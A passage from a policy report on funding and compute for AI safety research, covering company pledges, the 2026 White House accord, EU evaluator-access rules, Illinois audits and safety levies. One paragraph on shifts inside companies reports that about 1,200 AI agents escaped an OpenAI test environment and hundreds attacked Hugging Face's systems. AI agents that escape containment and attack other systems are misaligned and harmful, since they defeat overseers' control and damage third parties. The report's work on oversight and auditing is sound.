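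Credits also make researchers dependent on the donor. Credits from OpenAI do not help anyone test Google's models, so a researcher who wants to compare developers must get support from each of them. An evaluator who relies on credits from the company it evaluates may worry that a harsh report will end them. Cash that passes through an outside administrator reduces this dependence.

### Larger gifts to science

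In October 2026, eleven companies pledged a much larger sum to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to scientific research. The total was $2.4 billion in compute credits and science tools, about 240 times the launch figure of the AI Safety Fund. The Vanguard USA lists the amounts from a White House fact sheet:

| Company | Pledge |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
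| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic, Google | $150 million each |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each |

The credits support more than 15 federal agencies working on science challenges in areas such as energy, health and space. Some safety research might qualify, but the companies have not reserved a share for it. The pledge is still a useful comparison because it shows what companies will promise a government science programme. Their motives may be partly commercial, since scientists who learn to use a company's tools may later buy them.

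The White House did not publish a delivery period, a split between agencies or an explanation of how the companies calculated the dollar values. Nvidia's $1 billion could therefore be $500 million a year for two years or $100 million a year for ten. If the companies used list prices, the agencies might have been able to buy the same computing for much less, because large customers often negotiate discounts.

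That month Nvidia also made a smaller but more relevant pledge of $50 million a year in computing for safety research in the United Kingdom. Each year's donation would be worth about five times the AI Safety Fund's total at launch. Because the pledge is annual, recipients could notice a shortfall within a year, though they would still need to know which prices Nvidia used to value the computing.

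### Shifts inside the companies in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), slowed its other development and paused work on Astra, its next model, according to Holland & Knight, an American law firm. A pause frees chips, but the developer can use them for customers or other capability research instead of safety experiments.

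OpenAI also reportedly moved 5% to 10% of its compute to safety in 2026. If that is a share of the $50 billion that Brockman expected the company to spend on compute that year, it is worth $2.5 billion to $5 billion. If it is a share of research and training compute alone, which made up about half of OpenAI's total in 2025, it is worth about half as much. The size of the increase also depends on whether the 5% to 10% was added to existing safety compute or includes it.

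Even the lowest of these figures is large next to the 2023 pledge. In the last year of the table, the pledge would commit at most 0.7% of OpenAI's compute to alignment research if the company spread the work evenly. Half of 5% is 2.5%, more than three times as much. If the reported shift is real and lasts, it matters more than the older pledge, although no comparable set of sources has said how much compute was delivered. A broad definition of "safety" could also make the real increase smaller, since it might include work that OpenAI would have done anyway.

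Anthropic announced delays and staff moves on 30 November. These measures don't add compute, but they affect how useful it is. Extra chips do little for a safety team with too few people to run experiments, whereas Leike's team had enough people but too few chips. A delay gives a team more time to use both before a release. Its effect on the whole industry depends on rivals, which in Gan's model slow down only partly in response.

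Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies can also influence one another through recruitment. He tells people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies take much more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this passage from Amodei's second essay on slowing AI development, finds this plausible but cautions that applicants may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them because they know what Anthropic likes to hear.

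This pressure probably works best for practices that applicants can see. They may be impressed by a published test report but may never hear about a larger compute budget for a safety team. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He gives no amounts, and thezvi thinks the company's record is mixed. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

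### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

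The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
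- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the promise of controls and several layers of audits a significant positive step, in a post that appears in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026).

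The accord does not set an amount of compute, in chip-hours, money or a share of the total. Each of the first three layers needs some, but the amount depends on choices the accord leaves to the companies. One developer might run a full set of dangerous-capability tests every week during training, while another runs a short set once before release, and both could say they monitor their models. The second developer's tests would use far less compute and would be more likely to miss a problem that appears halfway through training.

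The external audit is just as flexible. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two auditors might test different things with very different budgets. The companies could narrow these differences by agreeing on minimum standards at their regular meetings.

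The accord does add an outside check, which OpenAI's 2023 promise lacked. An outside auditor examines the controls and reports to a board committee, which will make it harder for the board to claim later that it did not know about a weakness. But the auditor is there to assess whether the controls work. Unless the companies ask for more, nobody has to tell the auditor how much compute the safety teams requested and how much they got.

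### Why companies cannot simply agree on limits

In Gan's model, a minimum safety share reduces risk far more when it is combined with a common limit on capability research. Companies that agree to such a limit may break US antitrust law, because they would be competitors agreeing to produce less.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts judge agreements in one of two ways. Some, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, so courts do not ask whether they did harm or had a good purpose. For others, courts use the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the damage.

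The choice between the two largely decides the case. Holland & Knight think a court could treat an agreement to slow capability research as a restriction on output. If the court found that the agreement had no other purpose, even a compelling safety argument would probably not save it. The firm thinks a court would see the agreement very differently if the companies invested jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule. A law firm that advises companies has reason to stress the legal risk, but the distinction matters for compute.

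A company that pledges a share of its own compute without an agreement with its rivals raises little difficulty of this kind. A jointly financed fund for safety research resembles the second version in Holland & Knight's comparison, while a shared cap on training compute resembles the first. Amodei has suggested limits on training compute as one possible form of coordination.

An agreed minimum safety share lies between them. If six companies promised each other that they would use at least 10% of their compute for safety, they could describe this as a joint investment. Yet a company that is short of chips would have to cut other work to keep the promise, and a court might ask whether the promise was meant to do that. The answer could depend on whether the companies remained free to buy more chips. The standards that the accord's signatories discuss at their meetings raise a similar question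 if they affect how fast anyone may train a model.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal statute on joint research, offers some antitrust protection, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial. The firm recommends that companies involve the government, and it sees a role for new legislation. Amodei, in his first essay on slowing development, also wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or waivers of antitrust rules. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with broad access, without waiting for a waiver because a company can do that alone.

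This gives compulsion an advantage whether or not companies are sincere. If a statute sets the limit, companies are obeying the law instead of making a deal with their competitors. A voluntary system can fairly easily raise money for safety and pay for audits, but it has trouble delivering the common limit on speed that accounts for most of the effect in Gan's model.

### What makes a pledge checkable

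The people best placed to check OpenAI's 2023 pledge worked for OpenAI. When they left, the company made them sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised it publicly. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause. In its 2024 letter to the senators, sent after the team had ceased to exist, the company promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones.

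An outside recipient is freer than a company's own researchers to say whether promised compute arrived. A university that expects 500,000 chip-hours in March, for example, knows by April whether it received them. But it can judge only its own award, so a large programme also needs a public list of what the company delivered to each recipient. Chip-hours of a stated type, or tokens on a named model, are better units for that list than dollars of credit, because the donor sets the price of a credit.

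When compute stays inside a company, someone with access to the usage records has to check how much was used. OpenAI could have promised 10 million H100-hours for research on aligning superintelligence by July 2027, with at least 2 million in each year, and hired an outside firm to publish the annual total. (The figures are invented.) That promise would have kept the fixed base and avoided the confusion over percentages. The annual minimum would have ruled out leaving everything to the final year, and the published totals would have made any first-year shortfall public after twelve months.

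The outside firm would still have to know how much compute OpenAI was using on the problem before the pledge. If OpenAI's researchers were already using 3 million H100-hours a year, they would use 12 million over four years without any pledge. OpenAI could then cut that compute by a sixth and still deliver the promised 10 million hours on schedule and pass every annual check.

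## Compute and model access owed to evaluators and auditors

A law can require a developer to let outsiders test its models and to supply the model access and compute the tests need. This can be a much smaller burden than giving up a fixed share of its compute, and its size depends on the test. The European Union has come closest to such a duty. Its voluntary code sets out what evaluators should receive, and a binding law lets its own officials demand access. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but its statute is much vaguer about what an auditor may use.

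### What the EU Code promises evaluators

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Companies that provide the most advanced ones must address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives these companies a detailed way to demonstrate compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

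The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, publishes that chapter. Signatories must assess each model before putting it on the European market. The developer's staff test the model, and independent outsiders must also test it, except in two cases.

A developer can skip the outside tests if the new model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and must know of no other difference that would make it materially riskier. The new model must also score no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill, apart from small increases that don't affect the risk. A cheaper version of an existing model could pass, but a new flagship usually couldn't, because developers build flagships to score higher. The developer compares the models separately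 for each risk, so a model might need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference, even if no outsider ever tested it.

The other exception covers a developer that looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. Developers could use this exception often if evaluators are scarce. A developer might even qualify for it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

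When an outside evaluation goes ahead, the developer owes the evaluators four things:

- Access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, raw output probabilities, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Information, such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results.
- Time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
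- Other resources. These include compute budgets that allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats, as well as engineering support to find bugs or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. They may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. They also promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who follow certain rules. This partly addresses the concern that a developer will cut off an evaluator's credits after a harsh report,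 though the developer could still choose someone else for the next model.

An evaluator qualifies as independent only if it does not depend financially on the developer. An evaluator that relied on a single developer's credits to operate might therefore not qualify, even though the developer must supply compute for the test itself.

### How much compute is adequate

The Code sets no figure for a compute budget, yet the budget limits what an evaluator can conclude. If the dangerous behaviour never appears in *n* independent runs of a test, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 3/*n* of runs. Thirty clean runs therefore rule out rates above about 10%, while 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1%. At $50 a run, the lowest metered price in *FutureSim*, 30 runs cost $1,500 and 3,000 runs cost $150,000.

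An evaluator may need permission to do many runs in parallel, as well as money. If each run takes six hours, 3,000 runs would take 750 days one after another. An evaluator with 20 business days might spend half of them building and debugging the test, which leaves about 14 calendar days for the runs. It would then need at least 54 parallel runs around the clock, and more if a bug forced it to start again. If the developer capped parallel runs at ten, the evaluator could finish only about 560, and it could not rule out a rate below roughly 0.5% however much it was willing to pay.

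One provision partly defines "adequate" by requiring that the tests draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could. If the scenario involves criminals who could spend $100,000 on queries, a test with a $5,000 budget probably falls short. But the developer writes the risk scenarios, so it also makes the first estimate of what the attackers can afford.

### What the Commission can enforce

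A company that signed the Code and gives evaluators too little compute has broken a commitment. The European Commission enforces the Act, so to penalize the company it would have to show that the company also breached a legal duty. Meta did not sign the Code and has to meet the same legal duties in another way.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security reports. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

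Article 92 of the Act contains the important power for evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and can appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. A further regulation sets out the details and has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

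Under that regulation, a Commission decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the time limit. Access can include the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The decision may also set minimum requirements for latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much it can process in a given time). A developer can guarantee a certain throughput only by keeping enough chips free. If the evaluator in the earlier example worked for the Commission, the decision could therefore require capacity for 54 runs at once. This is probably the closest the EU rules come to requiring developers to provide compute for safety work, but it applies to one evaluation at a time and helps outside experts only if the Commission appoints them.

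These powers change the Commission's bargaining position because it could now issue a decision with a deadline. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described how regulators depended on companies to volunteer access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model but had not reached the point of discussing possible access. A spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had asked for it.

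The Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients. If their answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation under Article 92. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such requests can reveal how little compute an evaluator received, but they don't give the evaluator any more.

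### What an Illinois auditor can ask for

Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo compliance audits, which may or may not involve testing their models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days to start. The law is the first in the United States to require such annual audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law firm Cooley notes that California and New York regulate frontier developers without requiring such audits.

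The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but may not tie the payment to the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the law. The audit provisions do not mention compute or model queries.

An auditor's right to test a model may therefore depend on what counts as "materials". Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed every test of its ability to help build a biological weapon. Records would show that the tests took place, but the auditor might need to repeat some of them to find out whether the reported results were right. The developer could reply that the audit concerns its published safety framework, reports and internal controls, for which documents are enough. The auditor would have a good answer, because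 the section of the law being audited also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor can hardly judge such a statement without checking the facts.

Even if the auditor won that argument, the law would guarantee outside evaluators little. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum for their time, access or compute. A developer could promise them two days of ordinary queries, keep the promise and pass the audit.

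The developer can also require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. It then publishes the audit report with redactions. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, although the developer must keep a copy.

Congress may face the same choices. Two federal legislators, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", which DLA Piper mentions as an example of independent audits being considered elsewhere. Unless a federal audit law explicitly entitled auditors to model access and compute, they would have to negotiate for both, as they may have to in Illinois.

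### Levels of access and assurance

Words like "adequate" and "reasonably necessary" leave a lot of room for such negotiations. Charnock and colleagues try to narrow it by sorting access into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box: questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
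| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as activations or output probabilities | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

In the Code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels match these standards, though they expect the standards to change. If they are right, AL1 is too low for a new flagship model, because the Code requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art.

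Better access can save compute. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only text would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can read the model's output probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer from a single pass. The saving is smaller in practice, because a model can express the same dangerous advice in many ways, and the evaluator has to think of them. Fine-tuning at AL3 adds to the compute needed, because it involves training on machines that hold the weights, and those machines will usually belong to the developer.

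In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits by how far outsiders can trust their conclusions. At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. They consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole organisation. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. At AAL-4, the auditor would verify claims continuously and could rule out significant deception by the company.

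Full access to a model does not guarantee a high level of assurance, because the developer could grant it for a version that it never deploys. An auditor seeking a higher level of assurance would also need to know which version customers and staff were using.

Brundage and colleagues expect costs to rise with each level, and the need for compute probably rises too. An audit at AAL-1 can end after one round of tests, whereas continuous verification needs a permanent supply of compute. They also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major update. If a developer changed its model every month and each change required a new $150,000 test, the compute would cost $1.8 million a year.

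The proposal says auditors should see confidential information that includes how a company allocates its compute. An auditor with those records could have checked whether OpenAI kept its 20% pledge. Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they have an interest in more auditing as well as experience of its limits.

### What evaluators have received

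The Future of Life Institute compared the practices of eight developers for models from 2025, before the Commission could enforce the Act. Much of the information came from the companies' own answers to a survey. Three of them disclosed both the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had and the deepest kind of access:

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest access to the model |
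| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than two and up to three weeks | Queries to a version without safety training or filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than three and up to five weeks | Queries with the safety filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Queries to a version without safety training or filters |

All of this access is black-box, even where the developer removed the safeguards. The Code suggests 20 business days, or four weeks, for most tests, and even OpenAI's most favoured evaluator got less. At least one of xAI's evaluators got more than four weeks, and one of Google DeepMind's may have. Google DeepMind and xAI gave evaluators higher query limits than ordinary customers but still capped their use. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it set no such limits. The comparison found no mention of outside evaluators for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

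Limited access can change what evaluators are able to conclude, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI received an early snapshot of the model on 22 September 2025 and had less than a week to test it. Anthropic used summaries of the outside findings to repeat the work and compare results for the snapshots and final versions. AISI's tests covered the snapshot, so readers had to rely partly on Anthropic to know whether the findings still applied to the product. OpenAI avoided some of this problem by giving evaluators both early versions and the final release candidates.

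An evaluator with plenty of compute may still not control what the public learns. OpenAI made the final decision on which excerpts went into the system card, the document it publishes with a model. Google DeepMind's own experts wrote the reports and rated the severity of the problems that outsiders found. The Code's limit on publication delays appears among the duties for models already on the market, so it may not help an evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement to test a model before release.

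### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely to its own staff. An evaluator who starts work shortly before a public release cannot prevent harm from internal use. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised could follow a model through training instead of receiving a copy at the end.

Embedded evaluators can also use the company's own machines, which makes it easier to give them deep access without the weights leaving the company. But an evaluator who needs 5,000 chip-hours competes with the company's researchers for them, much as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. Broad access to documents doesn't solve this problem. A developer could reserve a fixed amount of compute for embedded evaluators and let them report publicly if they don't receive it.

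People who work beside a company's staff for months may also become reluctant to criticise them. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for anyone who moves between industry and auditing. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it.

### Developers' objections

Developers have good reason to worry about security. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator could use output probabilities to work out details of a model's design, or use a version without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Someone who evaluates several companies might also carry knowledge from one to another, even unintentionally. A government can pose a similar risk. The Decoder reports that when a journalist asked how the Commission would protect any access it received, its spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics.

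The objection is much stronger against handing over weights than against supervised queries. Evaluators can run many deeper tests through an interface that never gives them the weights. Developers can also issue temporary accounts, record what each evaluator does and keep the most sensitive documents in a room on site. The Code requires evaluators to have suitable security practices and to protect commercial secrets. Charnock and colleagues conclude that such measures can probably contain the risks. Some newer privacy tools are too inefficient for very large computations, so a developer that insisted on them might have to supply more compute for the same test.

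Developers also have legal reasons to want audits kept confidential. Cooley warns them that an audit report could serve as a roadmap for regulators or as evidence in a lawsuit. For the public, giving regulators and courts that information is partly the purpose of an audit. But a company that fears its own audit may keep fewer records or give the auditor as little as the law allows. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish redacted reports while boards, executives and in some cases regulators see the full ones. This would protect trade secrets but do little to reassure a developer that mainly fears regulators.

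The cost of compute is a weak objection for the largest developers, since a $150,000 test is about 0.0015% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Smaller developers could find the cost harder to bear, but the Code lets them ask the AI Office for support. Delay may hurt developers far more than the compute bill. Twenty business days is almost a month, and in Gan's model a month's lead improves a developer's chance of winning the race. The developer can start the evaluation on an early version to reduce the delay, but this brings the uncertainty seen in the Sonnet 4.5 case. A rule that covers every rival removes most of the competitive loss. A voluntary code cannot do this while a company like Meta stays outside it.

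Developers can also complain of duplicated tests. Nine organisations tested GPT-5, and five of them covered biological risks. Their methods ranged from question sets to attempts to break the safeguards, so much of the overlap was probably useful. It would be more wasteful for several governments to demand the same test. Signatories of the Code can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Illinois will let developers rely on equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents, and governments could recognise one another's evaluations in a similar way. They should be careful about relying on a single test, though, because a mistake in it would mislead them all.

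## How a compulsory share or levy would be set

Legislators designing either a minimum safety share or a cash levy must decide which companies the law covers, what it measures, what the rate is, and whether companies contribute compute or cash. They must also decide when contributions are due, whether companies can trade or save their obligations, and what happens to companies that fall short. The published proposals settle only some of these points.

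### What people have proposed

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, though the group calls its ideas tentative. It wants the US government to be able to influence how soon companies develop AI systems above a given level of capability, which it calls "pacing" the frontier. Minimum shares of compute are one of four options, alongside a temporary pause, a ban on using the newest models to do AI research, and a ceiling on each company's estimated risk.

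The minimum shares might, for example, require a frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers. It would have to use at least another 25% for transparent safety research or donate that compute to safety nonprofits. This would leave at most 5% for capability research.

"Transparent" means that the developer publishes its results and most of its code. The AI Futures Project chose this condition because it expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and most projects to be a mixture. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the rules until they produced safety progress without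 much capability progress, then raise the minimum to perhaps 25%. The group also recommends a pilot now, at 5% to 20%.

It warns that if companies must publish too much, they may keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to real systems. Under the customer minimum, a developer could sell model use to an outside firm, count it as customer service, and buy back training data that the firm made with the model. To close this loophole, the group would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Even with a customer minimum of 100%, which amounts to a pause, companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could keep making models cheaper to run.

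The group's most serious reservation about a constant percentage is that it gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the risks are higher and AI systems could help more with safety research.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That target is broader than a share of compute because R&D budgets also pay for salaries and data, so a company could move towards it by hiring people, without adding any chip-hours.

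On the last page of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks whether governments should tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research. He raises this levy only as a question and does not give a rate or say who would pay. A report on the work by his business school, Stanford GSB (2026), lists the tax among his ideas for slowing the race between developers. Even before the revenue was spent, the tax would make compute more expensive. In Jensen and colleagues' model, higher compute prices raise safety only if safety and performance trade off strongly enough.

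The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, are likely to pose severe risks. The government would give a company incentives to move compute and staff away from that research only if the company crossed a threshold. The compute and staff could go to customers and new applications, or to work that makes AI models safer or society more resilient. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who give a shorter version of the plan in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing this research outweigh the downsides.

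Under two of IFP's tests for any near-term policy, a levy should cost little if the risks turn out to be small and should not put more cautious companies at a systematic disadvantage. A permanent flat share could fail the first test because developers would owe it whether or not the risks appeared. IFP's own plan might not increase safety compute, because a company could respond to the incentives by moving compute only to customers.

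### Which companies the law covers

A law aimed at frontier developers needs a test to identify them. Illinois uses both a company's revenue and the size of its largest training run. A law could instead set a spending threshold, say $5 billion a year on research compute. If companies above the threshold owed 10% of all their research compute spending, a company that spent $4.9 billion would owe nothing, while one that spent $5.1 billion would owe $510 million. Companies near the threshold would have a strong reason to stay below it, perhaps by handing some research to a contractor.

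Charging the levy only on research compute above $5 billion would cut the second company's bill to $10 million. But a company could still lower its bill by splitting up. A company with $30 billion of research compute would owe $2.5 billion, but if it split into two companies with $15 billion each, they would owe $2 billion in total.

Legislators could close that gap by treating companies under common ownership as one. But this rule is hard to apply to Google and Meta, whose AI labs belong to much larger businesses. Epoch AI points out that only part of these companies' enormous chip fleets goes to their frontier labs. If legislators count all of the parent's chips, Google owes safety compute on chips that have nothing to do with frontier models. If they count only the lab's chips, Google can lower what it owes by moving research to another division.

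A fixed threshold will also apply to more companies over time. A company that spends $1.5 billion on research compute would cross the $5 billion line within a year if its spending grew fourfold annually, as Anthropic's does. Including that company may be right if its models have become as dangerous as those the law was meant for, but legislators should decide that deliberately.

### What the law measures

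Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. For a developer that spends $40 billion a year on compute, close to Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, 73% is $29.2 billion. If that were the base for a minimum safety share of 10%, the developer would owe $2.92 billion of safety compute. If it already used 6% of the base for safety, roughly Anthropic's share in one week of 2026, it would be spending $1.75 billion and would have to add $1.17 billion.

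The base is an assumption. The 73% includes free users and internal use as well as research, and it comes from an earlier period than the $40 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half, and excluding that cost lowers the share to about 66%. The table shows how the bill changes with the base, with existing safety compute held at $1.75 billion. The revenue figure is Anthropic's annual pace in the second quarter.

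| Base | Size | 10% minimum | Extra safety compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All compute | $40 billion | $4.00 billion | $2.25 billion |
| All except paying customers (73%) | $29.2 billion | $2.92 billion | $1.17 billion |
| The same, without free users (66%) | $26.4 billion | $2.64 billion | $0.89 billion |
| The 73% base, exempting the first $5 billion | $24.2 billion | $2.42 billion | $0.67 billion |
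| Revenue | $46 billion | $4.60 billion | $2.85 billion |

The last column assumes that existing safety work counts toward the requirement. A cash levy that gave no credit for that work would cost the full amount in the third column, so a cautious developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

All compute is probably the easiest base to measure, because nobody has to separate research from serving customers. But a developer would owe more whenever it won new customers, even if its research stayed the same. Research compute is closer to the source of the risk, but charging for it would give developers a reason to label research workloads as something else. The research share also changes a lot without any relabelling. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to estimates Gan collects. If total spending stayed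 the same, that change would cut what OpenAI owed by a third.

Revenue is hard to hide because companies already report it to auditors and tax authorities, but it is a poor guide to compute. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later. A 10% levy on revenue would have grown fourteenfold over that year, from $116 million to $1.63 billion, while the same rate on compute and infrastructure costs would have grown less than fourfold, from $233 million to $895 million. A new company that trained a dangerous model before selling anything would owe nothing under a revenue-based levy.

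Calculating the share from the R&D budget, as Bengio and his co-authors propose, would require a company to separate research staff from other employees. Outsiders can't yet do this for Anthropic. Epoch AI could not isolate Anthropic's staff costs when it broke down the spending of three AI companies.

A tax on chip purchases, which is one reading of Jones's idea, would target frontier developers poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so cloud companies would pay the tax and pass on as much of it as the market allowed. Epoch AI reports that frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI compute, so much of the tax would fall on other users. Chips already in data centres would go untaxed unless the tax also covered ownership or use.

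A tax's deadweight cost is the value lost when it prevents useful activity. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog that had proposed a tax on GPUs, concedes to a critic, Brian Albrecht, that such a tax has significant deadweight costs. The blogger defends it only as a source of emergency revenue when other taxes already raise nearly all they can and government debt threatens to spiral. A safety tax is easier to justify if compute itself creates danger, since discouraging some of it is then part of the purpose, but a tax on every chip discourages a hospital's image analysis as much as a frontier training run.

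### The rate

The proposed percentages apply to different totals, so they are easy to misread. The AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of all compute, so the developer in the example would have to commit $10 billion. The nearest equivalent to what Bengio and his co-authors want is a third of the developer's research base, or $9.7 billion, so the two demands are almost the same. The AI Futures Project's starting rate of 5% comes to $2 billion, only $250 million more than the developer already commits to safety.

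The customer minimum would be a much bigger change. Serving paying and free users took at most about a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. A developer with that split would have to double the share it gives customers to reach 70%, and its spending on capability research would fall to $2 billion.
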